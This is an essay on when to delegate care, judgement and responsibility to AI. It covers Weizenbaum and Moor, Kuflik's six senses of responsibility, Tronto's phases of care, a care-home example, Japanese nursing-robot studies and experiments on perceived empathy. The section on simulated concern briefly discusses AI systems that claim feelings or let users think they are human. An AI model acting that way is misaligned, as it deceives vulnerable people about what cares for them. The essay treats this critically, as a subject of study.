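# When to Hand Care, Judgement and Moral Responsibility to AI Systems

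## What is handed over when a machine cares, judges or decides

Delegation means giving another party a task, or the authority to decide something, while keeping the power to take it back. Patients delegate to surgeons, families to care homes, and legislatures to benefits offices. Since at least the 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have asked how far people may delegate to computers, and hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and households now face the same question. It is hardest to answer when the work is looking after someone, judging a case that no rule settles, or answering for what happens afterwards, and there is no agreed standard for deciding whether to delegate such work.

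"Handing over" a job can mean handing over a task, the authority to decide, or responsibility for the result. Suppose a benefits office buys software for disability claims. If the software reads the medical file and writes a summary, it is doing a task. If its output settles the claim, so that a refusal takes effect unless someone reverses it, the software also has the authority to decide. Whoever is responsible for the result has to explain a wrongful refusal and put it right. These roles can be divided among people too, as when a junior doctor examines the patient, a consultant chooses the treatment, and the hospital answers to the family.

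Writers on AI disagree about whether responsibility can be transferred along with a task and the authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that allocates tasks and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability between the parties. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a machine in a human role replaces only the functional part of that role, and that people may redistribute the responsibility but can never eliminate it. If so, a system can be more reliable than any human at a task and still be the worse choice for the role. The first definition works well enough for a chain of human contractors, but applying it to a machine assumes that a machine can take on responsibility, which is the point in dispute. It is therefore safer to consider separately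 whether the task, the authority and the responsibility can be handed over.

### Weizenbaum's objection and Moor's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by using rules to turn keywords in the user's messages into questions. "I am blah" became "How long have you been blah", whatever "blah" meant. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary nonetheless asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and the astronomer Carl Sagan saw ELIZA as a possible basis for computerised therapy. Weizenbaum detested the idea, and in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he argued that there are "certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether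 or not they can do them.

Weizenbaum had two arguments. The first was that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, so nobody should yet give computers "tasks that demand wisdom". This argument would lapse if someone built a wise machine, but his second would not. *The Limits of Computation* quotes a passage in which he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may even be correct, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he was willing to grant that a computer might one day develop some sense of itself, but he objected that a computer, however intelligent, remains a stranger to human concerns.

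John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" and wrote that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. The philosopher James Moor gave a more careful answer in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that how well a computer performs a given intellectual activity is essentially an empirical question, and that for most activities nobody yet knew whether computers would catch up with humans. Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused an outsider's lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from elsewhere may treat the members of a community better than any of them could, and a computer may be very good at decisions about bacterial infections without ever having one.

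Moor also questioned what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If he meant the computer's internal workings, it doesn't matter that they are unfamiliar, so long as they reliably produce good decisions. If he meant the reasons a computer could give, those could be excellent, from detailed precedents to a superb theory of justice. Moor therefore wanted people to treat computer decision-making as an instrument and to ask in each situation whether it serves their goals better than a human decision-maker would. He rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently, since some work is so boring or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence. The one prohibition he kept was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them, because people judge every other decision by those goals and values.

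This reply is a strong objection to "always and necessarily", but a weaker one to the thought that a defendant might object to a flawless ruling because of what issued it. Moor partly concedes that thought when he traces the worry to responsibility. He says that computers cause their decisions but are not legally or morally responsible for them, and that "one cannot sue a computer".

His remark that nobody knew whether computers would catch up is out of date. In late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and more than a billion people use them. If it is wrong to let such a system make a judgement or care for a patient, the reason is generally not that the system lacks ability.

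### Deciding, and having the power to decide

Some people deny that computers decide anything. Moor responds by distinguishing two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means only arriving at a decision, as a volunteer in a card trick does by picking a card, regardless of what, if anything, happened beforehand. In the broad sense, it also includes the process of finding out what courses of action are open, evaluating them, and selecting one on that basis.

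The sceptic says computers decide only in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does. Moor's counterexample was a checkers program by A. L. Samuel. The program looked ahead a few moves, scored each resulting position with a formula whose terms stood for features of the board, and used the scores to choose a move. It adjusted the formula's weights by playing many games, sometimes against itself, and eventually beat a human champion. This is deciding in the broad sense, and it would be odd to deny that current systems decide too, since they do far more of the same.

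Moor thought deciding does not require consciousness, because people choose food and clothes without knowing why, and make complex driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. His examples show only that a particular decision need not be conscious, since the absent-minded driver is still a conscious being. But the broad sense of deciding does not require consciousness, and that sense is enough for working out what an office has handed over.

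Moor's other distinction, which matters more in practice, is between the *ability* to decide, which is competence, and the *power* to decide, which requires being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power to, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Either can exist without the other. A diagnostic system may outperform every doctor in a hospital and have no authority over treatment. A school authority may allocate places by random draw, and the result stands even though a draw has no ability to weigh anything. Showing that a system is able to decide therefore never by itself justifies letting it do so.

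Power can also shift to a machine without anyone choosing to hand it over. Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), pointed out that where no other expert advice is available, a computer's output may gain authority by default. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) leaves open the philosophical question of whether anything can hold authority over a person without being capable of moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. It separates this from the question of whether people will *act as if* a system had legitimate authority over them, which they may well do either way. A benefits officer who has never overturned the software's output has in effect given it the decision, even if the decision is formally hers.

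### Six senses of "responsible"

The philosopher Arthur Kuflik thought it misleading to say that computers are "responsible for more and more decisions", because "responsible" has at least six senses and only some of them fit a machine.

| Sense | What it means | Does it fit a computer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Causal | Being the immediate cause, as a hurricane is responsible for a fallen oak | Yes |
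| 2. Functional role | Playing a part in a working system, as the heart is responsible for pumping blood | Yes |
| 3. Moral accountability | Being a proper target of demands for reasons, apology and amends | Not yet, though Kuflik does not rule it out |
| 4. Honorific | Being a "responsible person", who takes care over how one's conduct affects others | Only if sense 3 does |
| 5. Role | Having a justified place in a division of labour, or a justly assigned task | In part: people can allot it tasks |
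| 6. Oversight | Reviewing another party's performance, ready to back it up, override it or suspend it | No: people must keep this |

Nearly all the controversy is about the third sense, which is close to what other writers call answerability. Someone is answerable if they can rightly be asked to justify an outcome and owe a reply. Kuflik describes a long, open-ended discussion in which the accountable person explains what she did and offers good reasons for it. She considers reasons she had missed and admits it when they are stronger than her own. If she has neither a good reason nor a good excuse, she apologises and looks for a way to make amends. A computer might manage the explanation. In 1999 Kuflik saw no computer that could take part in the rest, but he thought it "something akin to racism" to assume in advance that only flesh and blood ever could, because what should count is how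 a thing functions.

The fourth sense depends on the third because only a being that others can hold to account can be responsible or irresponsible. A lift that drops two floors is not irresponsible, though the firm that skipped its inspection may be. Kuflik calls the fifth sense an amalgam of the second and third. A nurse who is responsible for the night medication both performs a function and answers for performing it. If a machine takes over the round, it performs the function, but whoever set up the arrangement remains accountable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* draws the same distinction 27 years later.

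Kuflik argues that responsibility should stay with people because a computer's decisions only implement earlier human decisions about which factors to consider and how to weigh them. Moor objected that programs can evolve beyond what their programmers wrote, and then the original human decisions may have little to do with the result. Kuflik answered that whoever built a program capable of evolving must "in some sense" still bear the ultimate responsibility. His answer depends heavily on that qualifier. With machine learning, nobody picks the factors one by one, and even specialists often cannot explain the outputs, according to a post on the Blog of the APA (2023). There may therefore be a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it.

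The word "accountable" can mean much less than Kuflik's third sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a 2004 proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders to call some artificial agents "accountable" but not "responsible". They compare these agents to search dogs. A search dog can be the source of a morally important act, and its owner can correct it, but no one thinks it owes an explanation. On their view, people can likewise modify or delete a program that behaves badly. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects that talking about machines this way draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them.

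### Performing badly, and having nothing at stake

Caring for people and judging them both draw on two capacities that are easily confused. *Social competence* is the ability to read a social situation, including its norms and what people leave unsaid, and to act appropriately. A dinner guest shows it by remarking that it is getting late when the host starts stacking plates. *Relational responsiveness* is noticing how a particular person is affected, treating that as a reason to act differently, and staying open to that person's claims over time. A daughter who helps her father wash shows it when she notices that he goes silent if she hurries, slows down the next morning, and listens when he brings it up a week later.

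Recognising what people feel and caring about them can exist separately. A good swindler can tell what everyone in a room is feeling without caring what happens to any of them. A clumsy friend says the wrong thing at the funeral, sees that it hurt, and comes back the next day to try again.

An AI system can fall short in two different ways. It may perform badly with people, for example by pressing a new widow for her policy number or taking an old man's "I'm fine" at face value. Or it may perform well but have nothing at stake, so that neither the person's suffering nor their blame matters to it. Researchers can measure bad performance by comparing the system with nurses or caseworkers in the same situations, and the shortfall may shrink with the next model. (*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes current agents as severely lacking in the capacity for moral decisions, but the research it cites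 for this dates from 2020 and 2023.) Whether the system has anything at stake depends on what kind of thing it is, so a better score would not show that it does.

An essay by the philosopher James Lenman, reprinted in *Computer Ethics* (Weckert, 2007), shows the difference. Much of conversation consists of things like being delighted at a friend's pay rise or commiserating over an illness. A computer that passes for human could produce all the right lines, but the friend who took comfort in them would have been fooled. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about care, which it treats as a practice embedded in lasting social ties. It argues that chatbots offer "responsiveness without obligation and empathy without consequence". Responsiveness here means an apt and immediate reply, which is much less than the daughter's responsiveness.

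The objection to handing over judgement is about blame. An applicant whom a human official has treated unfairly can challenge the official's reasoning and hold him responsible for bias or carelessness. The Blog of the APA post questions what good it would do to blame a computer instead. Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro argue that nobody can punish computers because computers cannot suffer. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, John Snapper accepted that computers choose deliberately but denied that they can regret their choices.

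Complaints do affect AI systems. A chatbot apologises when a user defends himself with a sharp reply, and its developers may use such exchanges to train its successor. But the sceptic claims that the apology expresses nothing, because the system neither understands nor endorses the words.

Whether progress could ever remove this second shortcoming depends on what it means to have something at stake. Kuflik judges a thing by how it functions. Daniel Dennett similarly held that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be morally responsible, and he thought such machines were a real possibility. If they are right, engineers might one day build a system that blame can affect. Bernd Carsten Stahl replies that to understand a moral statement, one must belong to the form of life in which it has meaning, and those who tie responsibility to punishment hold that a responsible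 agent must be able to suffer. On either of these views, polished behaviour is no evidence that a system has overcome the shortcoming, and it makes the shortcoming easier to overlook.

Some objections to delegation have nothing to do with either shortcoming. Kuflik imagines a service called Gift-Perfect, which stores information about the people you love, works out what would please each of them, and orders and pays for it when you ask. The presents are excellent, but much of the point of giving a present is that the giver took some trouble to think about the other person. That is lost whether a machine or a human assistant does the choosing. The example is therefore a reason to choose presents yourself, but not a reason to delegate the choice to a person rather than a machine.

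## Dividing a role into tasks

A nurse's job contains dozens of tasks, which differ in how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone would notice it, and whether the patient minds who does the work. Asking whether a machine could replace the nurse is therefore not much use. A care home can make one decision about using a machine to remind residents to take their tablets and a different one about using a machine to wash residents.

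Listing the tasks doesn't settle who should do each one. Amitai and Oren Etzioni proposed in 2017 that people should accept AI caregivers wherever they are "not inferior to whatever human caregivers are available". Stokes and Palmer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing*, object that machines may eventually meet this standard for every task. The Etzionis expected people to stay better at reading between the lines, but Stokes and Palmer point out that software could already outdo people at reading fleeting facial expressions. If machines do meet the standard for every task, a hospital that follows the Etzionis' rule will have no nurses, only robots that diagnose, feed and bathe everyone flawlessly. Stokes and Palmer think most people would feel that something was missing there. They argue that the missing thing is caring, which is often a way of doing tasks rather than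 a separate task.

If that is right, a list of tasks can easily leave caring out. The Centre for Care's *AI in care* (2025) warns that AI may reduce care to a "datafied" list of things to complete. That is a good reason not to manage carers by such a list, but a home still needs a list to decide what to delegate. It has to include the things carers do that nobody has written down.

### Tronto's four phases of care

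*Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* sets out the political theorist Joan Tronto's four phases of care, each of which requires a particular quality.

*Caring about* means noticing that someone has a need, which requires attentiveness. Machines can do much of the noticing. A bed sensor detects immediately that a resident has got up, while a nurse at the far end of the corridor may not find out for twenty minutes. But the sensor detects only the needs its designers thought of, so it doesn't go off when a resident lies still because she is frightened.

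*Taking care of* means accepting that the need is yours to deal with and working out what to do. It demands responsibility. Software can send the alert to the nearest carer and suggest a response, but if it alerts four people, each may assume that another will go. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, argues that AI turns this responsibility into oversight of a system, and that carers then take the blame for failures that began in the system's design.

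*Care-giving* is the hands-on work, and it requires competence. Machines have most to offer here, and feeding robots and automated bathtubs already exist. Tronto treats competence as a moral quality, so a carer who means well but handles residents clumsily falls short morally. By the same reasoning, a machine's ability to lift people more safely counts morally in its favour.

*Care-receiving* is the phase in which the person's reaction shows whether the care met the need. Tronto associates this phase with responsiveness, meaning the recipient's response to care rather than the carer's relational responsiveness. A machine can record the reaction and adjust to it, but interpreting it is harder. Tronto, quoted in Hämäläinen's *Responses to vulnerability* (2020), holds that neither carers nor recipients can judge the quality of care from their own side alone.

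Kimani gives the example of a person with dementia who grows calmer when a robot detects distress and responds with soothing sounds and movements. She objects that the calm looks like good care and hides the loss of a human carer's work. A more practical objection is that if a painful hip caused the agitation, the robot may have removed the only sign of it.

The phases make a good checklist. For any task, a home can ask who notices the need, who takes it on, who does the work and who finds out whether it helped. Buying a machine often settles only who does the work. The phases can't determine who should do what, however. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* similarly criticises care ethics in general, which it regards as a starting point for theory rather than a ready-made tool.

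### Criteria from nursing and from medicine

Stokes and Palmer propose three criteria for using AI in nursing:

1. It must not transgress the core values of nursing or the standard principles of bioethics.
2. It must not usurp the parts of caring that only people can meaningfully carry out.
3. It must support, open up or improve opportunities for nurses to provide those parts.

Stokes and Palmer ask whether a task is direct (the caregiver interacts with the patient) and whether it is fundamental (it meets a basic need such as food, washing, pain relief or privacy). If it is both, a person should be in the room by default. For example, a robot may feed a patient while a caregiver keeps the patient company. Fetching supplies is neither direct nor fundamental, and Stokes and Palmer see positive ethical reasons to give it to a machine, because that leaves nurses more time with patients.

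They allow exceptions when a patient prefers the machine or when a home is short of staff. The staffing exception could apply so often that the rule rarely would, since a shortage of staff is a common reason for considering robots. Japan's government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

The scope of the ban on usurping depends on whether care requires a carer with feelings. The demand that nurses gain time to care is easier to check, because a home can measure how long staff spend with residents before and after it introduces a machine. This demand also applies to the employer, since a lifting robot that saves an hour a night gives nurses no more time to care if the manager then cuts an hour from the rota.

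In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026), the American Medical Association accepts that individual tasks will change and says it does not aim to preserve all of them. It assigns physicians five enduring responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading the evolution of medical practice, stewarding the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession.

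This list is hard to use as a criterion. For example, it doesn't settle whether software may renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets. The framework calls for physicians to help define which responsibilities stay with physicians, so it gives more guidance on who should have a say in the decision than on how to make it. Leading medical practice, stewarding technology and advancing the profession are all roles in running medicine, and the association gives them to its own members.

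One way to tell whether a reason is a criterion or a claim to professional territory is to replace "physician" with "nurse" or "pharmacist" and see whether it still holds. Patients need someone they trust to help them interpret a frightening result and someone accountable for their treatment. Those are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't show that the person must always be a doctor. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, says that "physicians have to be in the loop". The same article describes a JAMA opinion piece, co-written by former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel, which argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. The association's list includes no test for deciding between these two positions.

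The nursing paper isn't free of professional interest either. Stokes worked for the American Nurses Association, and she and Palmer count preserving the place of humans in caregiving professions as an advantage of their view. Even so, their criteria are more useful, because applying them can lead a nurse to give up work as well as to keep it. People with a professional interest may also be right, since doctors and nurses know better than most what else goes on during a task that a machine might take over.

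### An evening round

Suppose a care home is considering what to delegate on its evening round. One resident, Mrs Hale, is 84 and has moderate dementia. She can sit up but can't stand without help. The carer's rota has six entries for her, and the right-hand column shows what the rota leaves out.

| Task | What a machine could do | What the carer also does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminders | Prompt her to take her tablets and log the time | Sees whether she swallows them, and hears that they make her dizzy |
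| Lifting | Take her weight between chair and bed | Feels that she is putting less weight on her left leg |
| Washing | Run an automated bath | Finds a bruise on her hip |
| Noticing distress | Detect that she is calling out or has left her bed | Works out what she wants |
| Deciding on restraint | Estimate her risk of falling | Asks why she keeps getting up |
| Telling the family | Draft a message | Learns from her daughter that she fell at home in the same way |

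The most common mistake in dividing a role is to hand over what is in the middle column and forget what is in the right-hand one. Washing is the clearest example. If an automated bath washes Mrs Hale, nobody sees the bruise, even though she may get just as clean and every record will show that the wash took place.

The home could make checking her skin a separate task and give it to a named carer. That would work, but while Mrs Hale barely notices someone looking at her hip during a wash, she may well mind undressing for an inspection. If the carer has to be there for the bath anyway, the machine saves effort but very little time. The home might reasonably leave the washing to the carer and look for savings elsewhere.

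Reminders are easier to delegate if the system calls a carer when Mrs Hale refuses a tablet or says something unexpected about it. If she doesn't object, a machine can also bear her weight when she is lifted, while a carer operates it and talks to her. A sensor can alert a carer when she is distressed, and the carer can go and find out what is wrong.

A care home should not use a resident's fall-risk score alone to decide whether to put up a bed rail or fasten a belt. A restraint trades some of her freedom for safety, and the score measures only her risk of falling. If she gets up every night because she needs the toilet, taking her there at ten may remove the reason for restraining her. A sensor that alerts staff as soon as she gets up may also help, since they then have less reason to stop her.

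Software can write to Mrs Hale's daughter that her mother ate well and slept. If Mrs Hale has a bruise, a carer should telephone the daughter, because she will have questions and someone has a duty to answer them.

No row lists the task of connecting what is noticed during the round. The dizziness, the weak leg and the bruise together suggest that Mrs Hale has had a fall and may soon have another. A carer who does the whole round can connect these signs. If one system gives the reminders, another does the lifting and a third runs the bath, each may do its job perfectly without anyone making the connection. The home then has to make someone responsible for reading all the records together, or leave one person enough of the round to notice the pattern.

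A care home can look for tasks of this kind before it buys anything. It can check last year's incident reports for what the carer was doing when she first noticed the problem. If many of the carers were washing a resident, then washing is also one of the ways they notice problems.

### What happened when care homes adopted robots

The best data come from nursing homes in Japan. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) uses surveys from 2020 and 2022, and 265 homes answered both. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists report that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with 3 percent more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people. As homes adopted more robots, fewer staff left, and the use of restraints and cases of bed sores fell. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with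 productivity* (2024), a think tank's summary of an earlier version, puts the decline in bed sores at 26 percent. However, robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

These are correlations, and they may arise because well-run homes buy more robots. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, tried to address this problem with 2017 data on 857 homes, 26 percent of which used a robot. Japan's prefectures planned to subsidise different numbers of robots, which made robots easier to get in some places than in others. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, the staffing differences they produced can be attributed to robots. On that assumption, adopting robots led to 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses, and managers were less likely to call keeping staff a problem.

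The whole increase was in staff on flexible, often part-time contracts, and the survey didn't record hours, so more staff may not mean more care. A simple comparison of homes with and without robots showed a difference of only 3 to 8 percent, so the larger figures depend heavily on the assumption about subsidies.

The anthropologist James Wright, however, saw care workers reject a lifting robot called Hug during his seven months in a Japanese care home. Over 80 percent of them reported back pain, he told Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, but they wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the robot moved residents "like a piece of luggage". They rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other two robots the home tried out, a robotic seal and a humanoid. The robots also made new work, since someone had to clean, store, update and move them. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't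 Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, sums this up by saying that robots need care too, but suspects that the seal did better than Wright and the staff believed.

This is probably partly because the machines were different. In the 2017 data, the most common type was the monitoring robot, which alerts staff when someone has fallen or left their bed. It saves carers some checking without interfering with their contact with residents. Wright's home tried one machine for lifting people and two for keeping them company, work that carers there valued doing themselves.

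Practice also matters. *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) compared transfer times with the same Hug robot in a home that had used it daily for over two years and a home that had just received it. In the second week, staff at the home new to the robot took 4.6 minutes per transfer and used it for only 13 of 74 transfers. By the fifth week they took 3.0 minutes. The experienced staff took 1.5 minutes and used it for 60 of 62. The comparison involved only five residents, and the experienced home had presumably kept the robot because it suited them. Even there, lifting by hand would usually have been quicker, at under a minute. In earlier research, though, the same team found that carers talked to residents about 2.4 times as much when they used Hug. If that holds up, using a machine can increase the unwritten parts of a task, such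 as talking to residents, as well as reduce them.

The findings may also conflict less than they seem to, because a home that employs more people after buying robots may need some of them to look after the robots. The economists' evidence on retention suggests otherwise, but a count of staff can't rule this out. Wright could observe how staff spent their time, though only in one home, where the trial failed.

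The carers Wright describes were willing to use technology. They kept their records on iPads, and the home eventually bought robot vacuum cleaners because nobody there wanted to clean the floors.

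## Whether care must come from someone who can care

The carers who rejected a lifting robot but welcomed robot vacuum cleaners believed that some work with residents should be done by a person. To see whether they had a good reason, suppose that two residents of a care home wake up frightened at two in the morning. A carer sits with one, a machine talks to the other, and both are asleep within twenty minutes. Neither is calmer, happier or healthier than the other the next day, or a year later. Was anything missing from the second resident's care because a machine gave it?

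Anyone who answers yes thinks that care has value apart from its effects. Some would object that the second resident can't have fared equally well, because having someone who cares about you is part of a good life, but that is also a way of answering yes. "Faring equally well" therefore has to mean equal in what a nurse or a questionnaire could record, such as health, comfort and mood.

### The argument that empathy must be felt

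Psychologists usually divide empathy into three parts. *Cognitive* empathy is recognising what someone feels, *emotional* empathy is feeling something of it oneself, and *motivational* empathy is wanting to help. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) accepts that a machine may become good at the cognitive part, but argues that medicine also needs the emotional part and that a machine can't have it. On this account, a doctor with clinical empathy imagines what a particular moment is like for a particular patient, and her own emotional response guides her. If the patient is worried, his worry affects her and draws her attention to what matters in his story. She doesn't observe a frown, recall what she feels when she frowns, and conclude that he is worried. Montemayor and his colleagues think a machine can only draw conclusions from outward signs.

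They credit felt empathy with three medical benefits. Patients often begin with hints, such as anxiously mentioning a recurring headache, and tell the rest only when they sense that the doctor understands why it matters. Patients also trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried by worrying news, and that trust makes them more likely to follow treatment, which they fail to do about half the time. Cancer patients who felt their doctor empathised with them during the diagnosis coped better afterwards and looked for treatment and support more actively.

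All three benefits depend on what the patient perceives, so a machine that gave the same impression might bring the same benefits. Montemayor and colleagues consider this possibility, which they call "empathy*", but reply that a system with no intention of helping anyone can get things right only by accident, so relying on it makes vulnerable people depend on luck. This reply is weak, because a reliable thermostat has no intention of keeping anyone warm, yet the room isn't warm by luck. They also say that the person giving empathy needs no particular conscious feeling, only attention to the other person, which is hard to reconcile with their demand for empathy that someone experiences.

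Another objection to requiring felt emotion is that hospitals don't require it of their own staff. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy in cognitive terms, as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and that AI systems can plausibly meet this definition. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for her tenth patient and still look after him well. If care required felt emotion at the time, her work wouldn't count as care any more than an AI system's would.

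### Care as a relation

Care ethics, the school Tronto's phases come from, handles the case of the exhausted nurse better because it locates what is missing in the relation between two people rather than in the carer's feelings at one moment. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, names three elements of care: responding to a patient's needs as they change, attending to him as a particular person, and being answerable for how one understood and met those needs. The nurse can do all of this while feeling numb. If she was short with the patient, he can tell her so the next morning, and she has to take it seriously.

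Carers and the people they care for have obligations to each other. Wagner draws on the philosopher Eva Kittay, for whom a carer owes a commitment to the other person's well-being that responds to what that person wants and says. He also notes that disability-rights writers have long objected to "care" that treats disabled people as passive recipients. According to Ethics of Care's *A.I. doesn't care*, a review of a 2025 book by the philosopher Vanessa Nurock, she makes a related distinction between mere connection, which technology supplies in abundance, and relation, which is reciprocal and rests on mutual responsibility. A resident owes a human carer some patience, the truth about whether he took his tablets, and perhaps thanks, but he owes a machine none of these. If machines did all the work, he would lose the standing of someone other people expect something from, which old and ill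 people already have little of.

This argument doesn't depend on what a machine feels, and it counts much less against using machines than against replacing people. Wagner accepts AI that assists a carer who stays accountable, is warier of AI that stands between carer and patient, and objects mainly to AI that takes over the relationship. His example is a system that messages patients after they leave hospital to ask about pain and fever and to reassure them. It may well catch warning signs, but the patients have nobody who notices what they leave unsaid.

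He also fears that hospitals will come to regard correct procedure as good care. In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, Green (2026) has the same fear about language, that once people accept that technology can "care", they will come to expect less of care. Neither Wagner nor Green offers measurements to support these predictions. But if they are right, comparing two residents would miss the harm, because fewer people would remember what was missing by the time anyone asked.

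### Whether simulated concern deceives

In 2002 the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to giving robot pets to lonely old people. He argued that most of the benefit depends on the owner mistaking the robot, at some level, for a real animal. He thought people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that it is wrong to make robots that encourage them not to.

Montemayor and colleagues extend the charge to talking machines. They call simulated empathy "manipulative and misleading" because it sets off social responses in the patient's brain when no living being is attuned to him. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* claims only that a reply which seems to share an experience is untruthful, however eloquent, because the system shares no experience. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) draws a comparison with placebos. As the newsletter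 Mindful AI explains, a placebo can bring real relief, but doctors may not lie to patients to produce it.

The charge of deception plainly applies to a system that tells a widow it is heartbroken for her or lets her think it is human. It is less clear whether it applies when the user knows what she is talking to. ELIZA's users knew that it was a simple program, yet the illusion of empathy persisted, as *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* notes. They may have been deceiving themselves, or they may have been like people who cry at a film, whom nobody has deceived. The comparison with film often seems fair for an adult who can understand and remember what the system is.

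The idea that people are playing along with a fiction when a robot seems to care for them doesn't fit a small child or a person with advanced dementia. Nurock discusses Meyko, a robot that reminds children to take their medicine and behaves rather like a concerned parent. A child may take the medicine to please Meyko, believing that there is someone to please.

### The defence of empathic AI

In their 2024 essay *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz and the psychologist Paul Bloom ask how expressions of empathy affect the person who receives them. They leave aside whether a machine can have empathy. The four had previously disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing at all, but they agree that people benefit from feeling heard, and that human welfare could improve if AI can make more people feel heard.

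Inzlicht and colleagues point out that human empathy is limited and unevenly shared. People tire of empathising and begin to avoid it. They empathise less with strangers and more readily with members of their own ethnic or religious group. They will even treat others unfairly to benefit the person they feel for. The researchers saw none of these tendencies in ChatGPT, but they relied on their own informal prompting, which is weak evidence that a system is impartial.

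Partiality is awkward for Montemayor and colleagues, who want the carer's feelings to guide her attention, because carers feel more for some people than for others. A resident who reminds the nurse of her father may get more of her attention than the rude man in the next room, whose pain is worse. A good nurse corrects for this out of a sense of duty, not through more feeling.

Inzlicht and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to a virtual agent than to a person because they were less worried about being judged. Montemayor and colleagues say that patients open up when they sense a doctor responding to them. Both may be true, depending on what the person is disclosing. A man might want a doctor to see how frightened he is of a headache but prefer to tell a machine how much he drinks.

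Although they praise empathic AI, they call it dishonest and manipulative to use it without telling people what it is, so the two sides agree on the clearest cases of deception. They worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will find ordinary friends disappointing, and that a system that validates everyone will validate people who are behaving badly. They also concede that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them, but leave that for researchers to test.

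Another argument for care from machines is that often no person is available to give it. Wagner describes how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, hospital staff gave isolated intensive-care patients a latex glove filled with warm water to hold, which they called a "love glove". In one study, the patients' blood oxygen rose and their blood pressure fell, although the researchers didn't compare the glove with a human hand. It would have been perverse to take the glove away because it felt nothing for the patients.

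The argument that a machine is better than nothing is strong on a night when no carer is free, but weaker as a reason to buy the machine, because somebody decided how many carers would be on duty. Green warns that companies and governments may treat AI as a cure-all while giving carers fewer resources. A manager who says "it's this or nothing" ought to be able to show what it would have cost to send a person.

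### What happens when people learn who wrote the reply

Psychologists have tested part of this dispute by showing people the same words under different labels. The largest set of experiments is in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited sixty seconds, and read a reply. An AI model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written theirs.

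Those participants found the replies more empathic. The effect size was 0.34, so the two groups' average ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the "human" group gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the "AI" group about 60 percent of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a different model and 272 participants and found a larger effect of 0.47.

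Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that when replies mainly showed understanding, people rated them almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI. The gap appeared when replies expressed shared feeling or concern. So people seem to accept understanding from a machine, but they discount its sympathy. They also discount a human's sympathy if they suspect that AI helped to write it.

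Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. According to the magazine Nautilus, 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years for a person's reply, and the rest took the chatbot's at once. In *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the research with 3,471 participants, some people would wait that long just for a person to read about their experience. The length of the wait did not affect the results. This suggests people were expressing their values more than making a plan, since a reply in two years is little use to someone who is upset today.

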